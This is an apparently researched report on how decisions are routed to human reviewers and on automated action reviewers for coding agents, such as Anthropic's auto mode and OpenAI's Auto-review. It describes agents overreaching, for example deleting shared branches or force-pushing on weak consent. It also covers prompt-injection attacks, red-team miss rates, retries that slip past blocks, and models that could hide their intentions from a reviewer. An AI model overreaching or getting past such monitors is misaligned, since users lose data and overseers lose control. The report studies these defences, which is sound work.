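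Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) review the work that followed in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed that the training objective Madras's team had used was inconsistent, meaning that a model could minimise it perfectly and still not learn the best rule. They replaced it with one that leads to the best rule, given enough data. They also argued that the model should specialise in the cases it keeps, so their training does not penalise its mistakes on cases that go to a person.

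Alves and colleagues think this specialisation is unsuitable for real workplaces. If half the claims officers are ill, the model has to decide cases that its training allowed it to get wrong. They therefore train the model on all cases, and a separate model to predict when each person will be right.

### Deferral when reviewers are few

Most of these methods treat each case separately. If one analyst is better than everyone else at every kind of case, the best choice for each case is to send it to her, and she soon has more work than she can do.

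Dividing the work well means comparing cases as well as people. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one fraud alert. Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first alert correctly and a 90% chance with the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If Ana takes the first alert and Ben the second, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping them gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, so Ana should take the second alert even though she is more likely to judge the first correctly.

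Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, do this for whole batches of alerts. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then searches for the best overall assignment that keeps each analyst within their limit. The limits can change daily without retraining. Training needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, whereas earlier methods for teams generally assumed that every analyst had judged every case.

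The researchers tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts. In one typical setting, approving a fraudulent application counted as about 17.5 times as bad as rejecting an honest one. In the table, a missed fraud counts as 1.

| How the alerts were decided | Average cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---:|
| Reject every application | 4.79 |
| The model decides alone | 4.58 |
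| Random assignment to the analysts and the model | 4.0 |
| Earlier deferral method, passing cases on when an analyst is full | 3.63 |
| Assignment of the whole batch within workload limits | 3.4 |

Across six settings, the system reduced cost by an average of 8.4%, though in one it did no better than random assignment. The gain depends on analysts making predictable mistakes, and in this study a formula generated the mistakes from the features of each application. Real analysts may err for reasons that aren't in the data, such as poor sleep.

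Cases on a social media platform arrive continuously, so a batch may never be complete. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) consider a platform where posts do harm while they wait in a queue. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds. They remove posts above the upper one, keep those below the lower one and review the rest. Lykouris and Weng identify two problems with this approach.

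Average harm is a poor guide to how much a review would help. Two kinds of post may have the same average harm, even though nearly all posts of the first kind are mildly annoying, while most of the second are harmless and a few are dangerous. A person can add much more by reviewing the second kind, since the software cannot tell which posts are dangerous. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the number of posts or reviewers, so the queue overflows at busy times and reviewers run out of borderline posts at quiet ones.

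Their alternative compares the expected loss from leaving a post to the software with the delay that one more case would cause. They add up the expected loss over the time that people will go on seeing the post, and estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. As that number grows, a post needs a higher expected loss to be sent to a person. For example, if the loss, suitably scaled, is 12, the system sends the post to a person when 8 similar posts are waiting but not when 15 are.

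In a simulation where review capacity fell by more than three quarters for a fifth of the time, this rule performed close to an idealised benchmark with the same capacity. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, even one that adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing. However, Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always discovers how harmful a post is, which the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect.

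### A guaranteed level of agreement

Confidence thresholds depend on the confidence being accurate, and language models tend to overstate it. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) offer a way to set the threshold without assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. They tested it on LLM judges, language models that compare two texts and predict which one people would prefer.

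An organisation first collects a few hundred cases that people have already judged. It starts with a strict threshold, so that the model decides only the cases it is most sure about, and counts how often the model disagrees with the people. It then lowers the threshold step by step. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the small sample, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target.

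Suppose an organisation wants the model to disagree with people on at most 10% of the cases it decides. At one threshold, the model decides 200 cases and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, so this threshold passes. At a lower threshold, it disagrees on 18 of 200, or 9%, but the true rate could be about 12%, so the organisation keeps the stricter threshold.

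Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs of summaries and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. They aimed for 90% agreement with people.

| Method | Share of cases judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold that just meets the target on the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
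| Three models in sequence, with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Allowing for sampling error reduced coverage very little and nearly doubled the chance of meeting the target. Jung and colleagues also improved the confidence estimate by showing the model examples of several people's preferences and measuring how far the resulting simulated annotators agreed. This halved the calibration error for GPT-4.

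In their system, a cheap model judges each case first and passes low-confidence cases to a stronger model. If the strongest model also has low confidence, the system leaves the case undecided. An organisation could send those cases to people, but at this target they make up 44.3% of all decisions. The models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones might leave fewer cases undecided.

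The guarantee covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong. It is also an average over all the cases the model decides, so a system could meet a 90% target while failing on every case about one unusual product. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones, so the organisation needs new labels when its customers or its model change.

### Trials of selective review

These methods are based on the assumption that reviewers do better with fewer, better-chosen cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on monitoring AI agents for hidden misbehaviour. Sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false positive rate of 1%. Jarmak cautions that this was an artificial test at a single threshold.

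Much stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast screening with real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

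Hernström and colleagues published the detection and workload results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the main result, the rate of interval cancers, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
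| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with a false positive rate of about 1.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any result that ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The trial therefore shows that the AI-supported arrangement was not appreciably worse on this measure, but does not show whether it was better.

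Interval cancers are especially useful because they reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. Few organisations have a comparable measure, since a customer whose refund a model wrongly refused may give up without complaining.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that low-risk cases can safely go without human review. The trial also introduced the AI's marks on the images together with the scores that directed second readers to cases, so some of the additional cancers may have been found because of the marks rather than the scores. It took place in one country with one AI system, so another programme would need to check the scores on its own patients.

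### How Meta orders its queues

Facebook's reviewers once worked through reported posts largely in the order they arrived. In 2020 the company, now called Meta, said it had begun to rank posts by how severe the possible harm was, how fast they were spreading, and how likely they were to break the rules. A post that might encourage suicide would come before spam, even if the spam arrived first.

This is close to the formula above, with the likelihood of a violation as p and severity and spread together approximating c. Meta has not published the weights, and its description leaves out d and t. A reviewer may need 20 minutes to judge a long video that depends on local slang, and may still get it wrong, so a ranking that omits d and t can lead reviewers to spend too much time on cases where review achieves little.

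Ranking is unavoidable when there are far more posts than people can review. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 Facebook figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

In January 2025, Meta said it would narrow the focus of its automated systems to illegal and high-severity material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. It would also require more confidence before removing anything, and had begun using language models as a second check on some posts. In the same announcement, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

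In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more such content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The figures are Meta's own and cover a short period, but they are what one would expect when an organisation raises its thresholds. Meta could measure the rise only because it regularly checks random samples of what users see, including posts that nobody has reported.

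### Confident errors and audit samples

Every method so far relies on the system's own confidence to identify doubtful cases. If a model gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence, the case gets a low score and never reaches a person. Reviewers' corrections then cannot improve the model either, because they only cover cases where its confidence was already low.

Lykouris and Weng simulate how long a moderation system can go on misjudging one kind of post. In their example, 95% of posts of that kind are harmful, but the queue always contains posts of another kind, which take precedence. A learning method that chooses posts only for their immediate value never selects the harmful kind for review, so it keeps misjudging them. They propose reserving one place in the queue for a post that the system needs to learn about, and reviewing that post first.

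A more general remedy is to audit a random sample of all decisions, whatever their score. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) recommend doing this alongside confidence thresholds, to find kinds of failure that the automated checks do not yet cover.

The number of decisions an organisation checks determines how low an error rate it can demonstrate. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks find no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that finds no errors in 300 random checks can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 checks, also with no errors. At three minutes each, these would take 150 hours instead of 15.

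This is reassuring about common errors but provides very little information about rare ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions a week, the guardrail missed 10 harmful decisions among the roughly 95,000 it did not flag. A sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including even one of them. For a 95% chance, the team would have to check more than 24,000. An organisation that fears a rare catastrophe needs to review the actions that could cause it before they are taken, because an audit will probably find the problem too late.

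The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every error in the cases they check. If they catch 80% of errors, finding none in 300 checks puts the true error rate below about 1.25%. If they catch 13.6%, the limit is about 7%. Auditors should therefore have more time per case than ordinary reviewers, and should not see the model's confidence before they decide.

Jarmak recommends taking extra samples from groups where the system is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match real traffic. Suppose 5% of decisions concern a new product. A team checks 150 of those and 150 of the rest, and finds six errors, all in the new product. The error rate for that product is 4%, and the estimate for all decisions is 5% of that, or 0.2%. Dividing six errors by 300 checks would give 2%, ten times too high. A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 15 decisions on the new product,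 and might well have missed the problem.

### Planted items and full queues

Audit samples help to estimate p, but estimating d requires cases with known answers. An organisation can plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing reviewers with both invented errors and near misses from the organisation's own records. For a near miss, an expert first establishes the right answer with plenty of time and resources. The organisation then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. The difference shows how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload, which would help a manager argue for more staff.

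Small numbers of planted items give only a rough estimate of d. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, d is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%. The low end of that interval would reverse the ranking in the earlier example, because closures rank above contract clauses only while reviewers catch more than two thirds of the errors in closures, assuming that d stays at 0.8 for contracts. An organisation should therefore plant items in each important category and combine several months of results.

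Planted items can also distort what they measure. Frequent ones weaken the low-prevalence effect and make reviewers look better than they are, and reviewers learn to recognise any that look artificial. The software must prevent a planted decision from taking effect when someone approves it.

Review quality should not drop when cases arrive faster than people can review them properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. To notice overload early, managers would track the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

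This differs from Lykouris and Weng's proposed rule, which lets less important cases bypass review when the queue is long. Their rule suits decisions that staff can reverse, such as refunds, where a delay may annoy the customer more than an occasional mistake. The agent should stop and wait for review before making a large payment or deleting a database, because the delay usually does less harm than a mistake would.

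Jarmak adds that the designer must decide how much work stops while an action awaits review. If one doubtful action halts every agent in the company, staff will soon find a way around the control. If the agent keeps working while it waits, it may build on a step that the reviewer later rejects. An approval can also go out of date. If a person authorises a database change at 9 a.m. and other agents then alter the same tables, the approval may no longer apply at 4 p.m., so the system should reject it and ask again.

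### Hard cases and small losses

A good selection method removes the easy cases, so reviewers spend all day on difficult ones. They may tire faster, and t will rise because the quick cases are gone. Jarmak also suggests, by analogy with Bainbridge's argument about lost skills, that people who see only anomalies may forget what normal behaviour looks like.

Selection should also help reviewers stay alert, because errors are more common among the cases they see. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how long people work without a break and how hard the selected cases are.

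The burden can also fall unfairly on the best reviewers. Alves and colleagues warn that their system might give the hardest alerts to the most skilled analyst, whose error rate would then look worse than a colleague's. They suggest regularly assigning everyone some cases at random and judging performance on those. These cases would also provide an audit sample and some easier work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* goes further and recommends reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, much like the unaided work that Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

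The other objection is that the ranking measures losses only in dollars. In the example, refunds rank at $0.40 a minute and never reach a reviewer, yet about six of the 300 are wrong every day. A $50 error is trivial to the company, but a customer who is short of money may have to go without food because of it. The people affected by small errors are also likely to be poorer on average than those affected by errors in contracts, so ranking by dollars gives more protection to people who need it less.

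Ranking posts by how widely they spread has a similar bias. A threat against one person in a small town may have only 20 viewers and so rank below a milder post by a celebrity. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta also gives posts by certain prominent users extra review before removing them. Meta's Oversight Board concluded in December 2022 that the programme appeared designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights.

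Choosing c properly would address some of this. A company that wrongly closes an account may lose $300 in future business, while the customer may be unable to pay the rent. If the company counted the customer's loss and set c at $1,500, the value of reviewing closures would rise from $4.80 to $24 a minute. It could also give the same loss more weight when the customer is poorer, but it would need to know customers' incomes, and many people would object to that.

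A guaranteed minimum is easier to administer. The team in the example could reserve 60 of its 600 minutes to check 30 randomly chosen refunds. This would avert $24 of expected loss on refunds but give up $240 on contract clauses, reducing the total expected loss averted by about 8%. Most wrong refunds would still go uncorrected, so the customers affected would need a simple way to request human review.

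## Automated reviewers: designs and developers' evaluations

Developers of coding agents have begun to pass most of the work of reviewing cases to automated reviewers, models that decide in a person's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released its version as a preview on 24 March 2026 and to all users on 10 July. OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April.

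Both companies are mainly trying to prevent overreach, in which an agent pursues the user's goal but does more than the user authorised. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (disused lines of development in a code project), and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another asked it to "cancel my job", and it chose the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Neither of Claude's commands looks malicious, so a reviewer needs to know what the user asked for as well as what the command does.

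### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a developer at the bank asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude starts by reading files and searching the code. Auto mode allows these steps without a check because they cannot change anything. It also follows narrow rules that the developer has set, such as permission to run a specific test command. It suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the reviewer.

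Claude then edits a file inside the project. Auto mode allows this too, unless the file is protected, because version control software records each edit and the developer can undo it. In effect, auto mode leaves these edits to be reviewed afterwards.

Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier. The first stage is a fast filter that answers only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. Any action it allows goes ahead immediately. If it answers "block", the same model receives the same information again with an instruction to reason carefully before answering, and the second answer determines whether the action goes ahead.

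The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It removes the contents so that instructions hidden in a web page cannot reach the classifier. A separate program scans the contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Restoring the explanations and contents made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test of overreach. A version that received only the commands missed the least overreach, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

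These omissions can leave the classifier without information it needs. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. For example, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

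A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task that nobody requested can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, then each action it takes, and finally the whole record of its work.

### Writing an organisation's rules into the classifier

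The classifier works from a run-time policy. Part of the policy is fixed and explains how to work out what a command does and whether the user authorised it. An organisation can edit the rest in ordinary prose.

By default, the classifier trusts only the current project and the servers that store its code. If the bank's developer asks Claude to save a test report in the bank's own cloud storage, the classifier may block the action as a leak to an outsider. An administrator can prevent this by adding a sentence that names the storage as trusted. Anthropic suggests describing the organisation's systems as you would to a new engineer.

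The administrator can also add block rules and exceptions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of rule | Example for a bank | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Never send customer records outside the bank's network | Nothing, while auto mode is on |
| Soft block | Do not change the payments database | An exception, or a request that names the exact change |
| Exception | Test databases may be deleted | A hard block |

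A request overrides a soft block only if it is specific. "Force-push this branch" authorises Claude to overwrite a project's shared history (a "force push"), but "clean up the repo" does not.

This gives the bank much more room than the 200-character topic definition in the first section, but individual developers can add exceptions that override the organisation's soft blocks. Administrators therefore need hard blocks for anything they are not willing to leave to developers. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends conventional rules, which software matches against the text of a command before the classifier runs. Administrators can also use these rules to require a person's approval for certain commands. The rules are predictable, but they can miss a command written in an unexpected form.

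Administrators can also remove protections by accident when they customise the policy. An administrator who writes a new list of soft blocks has to include a marker to keep the built-in ones. Otherwise, the new list replaces them all, including the rule against releasing software to customers without permission.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published results for both stages in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, so current error rates may differ.

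| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as much overreach. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks and miss about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block usually just makes the agent retry once, so the second stage is clearly worth having when the danger is a lost scratch file, but it may not be when the danger is a deleted customer database.

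The 17% miss rate is also very uncertain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is harder to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. The guardrails in the SafePyramid tests made a similar mistake with exceptions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

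### What happens after a block

The agent normally continues working after a block. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

The false positive rate determines how often harmless work triggers this return to a person. An agent would accumulate 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

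The limit of three matters more when an agent keeps attempting something dangerous. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because a model that blocks one command is likely to block a similar one. Still, each retry is another chance for a dangerous action to get through, which is a good reason to involve a person early.

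An automated job may have no person to ask. Auto mode originally ended such a job when it reached either limit. Anthropic says that under the current rules, the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's design starts with a sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex can work freely but by default cannot use the internet or change files elsewhere. Codex needs approval for anything outside it, and Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

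| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---:|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after approval | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 requests. With Auto-review, they had to answer three.

OpenAI tested Auto-review on a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This figure mainly measures how rarely Auto-review blocks requests that users would allow. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, and users may have been wrong to approve some of the requests that Auto-review denied.

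In separate safety tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. In a test of actions caused by malicious instructions, it caught 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code or send data out. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the additional misses not serious. They do not give the number of cases, so the uncertainty is unknown.

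Auto-review's miss rate of 9.7% on overreach can't be fairly compared with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI invented its cases, whereas Anthropic's were things Claude had actually tried to do. On cases that Anthropic invented, auto mode missed only 5.7%.

The two reviewers also receive different information. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. OpenAI's reviewer could check where the job number abc123 came from. But it also reads text that Anthropic withholds from its classifier, including anything an attacker has planted in a tool result.

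Auto-review interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, during a single turn. It never examines actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of those in the snapshot, so the sandbox has to be well designed. If a team puts the only copy of a customer database there, Codex may be able to delete it without triggering a review.

### Harm in real sessions

The tests above measure how well the reviewers classify actions. To investigate whether they also reduce harm, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious from 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of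 flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

Using flagged sessions is a major weakness because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems also flagged. The invented figures below produce the same result even though the two modes are equally harmful.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious, unrequested harm | 12 | 12 |
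| Flagged sessions, including all 12 harmful ones | 190 | 500 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer, since they would contain more actions that might trigger a flag. But longer sessions also give an agent more opportunities to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse. Anthropic does not publish the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

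The grading may also have favoured auto mode. Harmful actions that occur under auto mode are mostly ones the classifier failed to recognise as dangerous or unauthorised. If the grading model makes similar mistakes, it will miss some of them too. It would be less likely to miss the harm in manual sessions, because a model could have recognised much of it. People could check this by regrading a sample of the sessions.

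Anthropic also used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and it did not assign users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still a preview, so its users had chosen it, and they may have worked on different projects or given clearer instructions than other users. The result is encouraging, but auto mode may not have caused the difference. Anthropic could have got much better evidence by introducing the new default to randomly chosen accounts first and comparing them with the rest.

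### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic also involved two outside groups. One was Apollo Research, a UK start-up that studies AI safety, which worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot. Anthropic does not say whether it paid for the work. Apollo tested auto mode with simulated attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

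A second evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious instructions in material that an agent reads could make the agent harm its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against the company's latest models with no reviewer, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

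The same evaluation provides better evidence for OpenAI's rival product, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. The sandbox, which full access removes, may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

OpenAI's own testers, like Apollo's, found that automated reviewers can be misled into approving harmful actions.

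### A tired user or a careful one

Both companies argue that automated reviewers should be compared with how people behave when they face constant prompts. Anthropic relies on the usage records and the study of 1,053 testers described earlier. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully. Suppose 25% of a company's users have turned off the checks and catch nothing, 65% click through them and catch 14% of dangerous actions, and 10% are careful and catch 95%. If each user faces the same number of dangerous actions, they catch about 19% overall. A reviewer that caught 83% would make the company much safer overall but the careful users' work less safe. Those users may well maintain the most important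 systems.

A company can avoid this by keeping manual approval for some work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each tool call himself when he works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about customers in general, but their exceptions are sensible and match Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes to production systems.

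Total harm also depends on how much the agents do. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If the share of dangerous actions that get through falls from 86% to 17%, agents would have to attempt about five times as many dangerous actions for the number getting through to return to its old level. Working nine times longer between interruptions does not necessarily mean doing nine times more work. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among business customers who have adopted auto mode.

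Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or could act inside the sandbox.

### When both models make the same mistake

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns about shared blind spots, which is relevant here because each company by default uses its own models as both agent and reviewer. If a developer mistakenly calls a live database "the test copy", the agent and the reviewer may both accept the description, while a colleague who knows the system would object.

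Having a separate reviewer check the agent's actions should help to some extent. OpenAI argues that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat the need for approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic also prevents its classifier from reading the agent's reasons, so the classifier cannot adopt a mistaken argument from them.

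The published tests do not show how often the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes. OpenAI's cases are synthetic rather than mistakes that Codex made in real work, so they cannot show whether the reviewer tends to share Codex's mistakes. Anthropic's 52 cases are more informative because Claude actually attempted those actions, but they would not include a mistake that the agent, the staff and the later checks all overlooked. A better test would give experienced engineers plenty of time to examine a random sample of approved actions. A model from another developer could examine the same sample, which would show whether using different models as agent and reviewer finds more errors.

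### Who chose the reviewer?

When a person approves each action, the record at least shows who approved it. Under auto mode, blame for a deleted database could fall on the developer who started the agent, the administrator who described the company's systems to the classifier, or Anthropic. Under Anthropic's usage policy, users are responsible for what their agents do. Kunsman takes the same view of his own work: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

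This can make people responsible for actions they never saw, like the officials in Green's argument. But a developer who approves a fiftieth prompt without reading it has not exercised much judgment either, so manual approval often makes it clear whom to blame without making the mistake less likely.

Responsibility is clearer when people have chosen auto mode for themselves. Jeroen Vonk chose it before Anthropic made it the default, and accepted that any mistake would be his own fault. But in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complains that the change may have weakened teams' safeguards without anyone approving it. This is an opinion piece on a personal blog, but the documentation confirms that the default has changed.

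Auto mode is now the default for most enterprise customers too. In August, Anthropic left it optional for them and promised to notify their administrators before changing that. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators elsewhere can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. If they do neither, their staff's sessions will start with an automated reviewer once the software is updated.

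An automated reviewer also does not satisfy a rule that requires review by a person. If a bank's agent refuses a loan by updating a customer's record, the classifier might approve the update as routine. Anthropic's usage policy would still require a qualified person to review the refusal.

### The work left to people

Someone has to write the reviewer's policy and keep it up to date. OpenAI (2026) describes how its administrators set rules for Codex that staff cannot override, including which sandbox settings they may use. A network policy allows expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The amount of work needed to maintain a policy depends more on how often the company's systems change than on how many actions its agents take, so it is much easier to staff than approval of every action. However, a mistake in the policy can affect thousands of actions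 before anybody notices.

People also have to audit the reviewer's decisions. OpenAI logs users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of tool calls. When security software reports something unusual, an AI system examines the logs and gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the problem is serious. This process begins with an alert, so the company would also need to audit samples of actions to find harmful ones that did not trigger an alert. The samples should include approved actions, because an auditor who looked only at denials would never find a harmful action that the reviewer had let through. In OpenAI's snapshot, there were about 100 approvals for every denial.

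The number of denials is not good evidence of safety either. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial, which the company interprets as a sign that auto mode is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto would need to examine the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

Finally, people decide appeals. In both products, a user can look through recent denials and let the agent retry a denied action. In Codex, this permission covers one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still deny it if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. The person deciding is usually the developer who wanted the work done, so they have a reason to approve it. For serious actions, a company could instead require a decision from a colleague outside the project, and give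 that colleague the developer's original request and enough time to check what the action would do.
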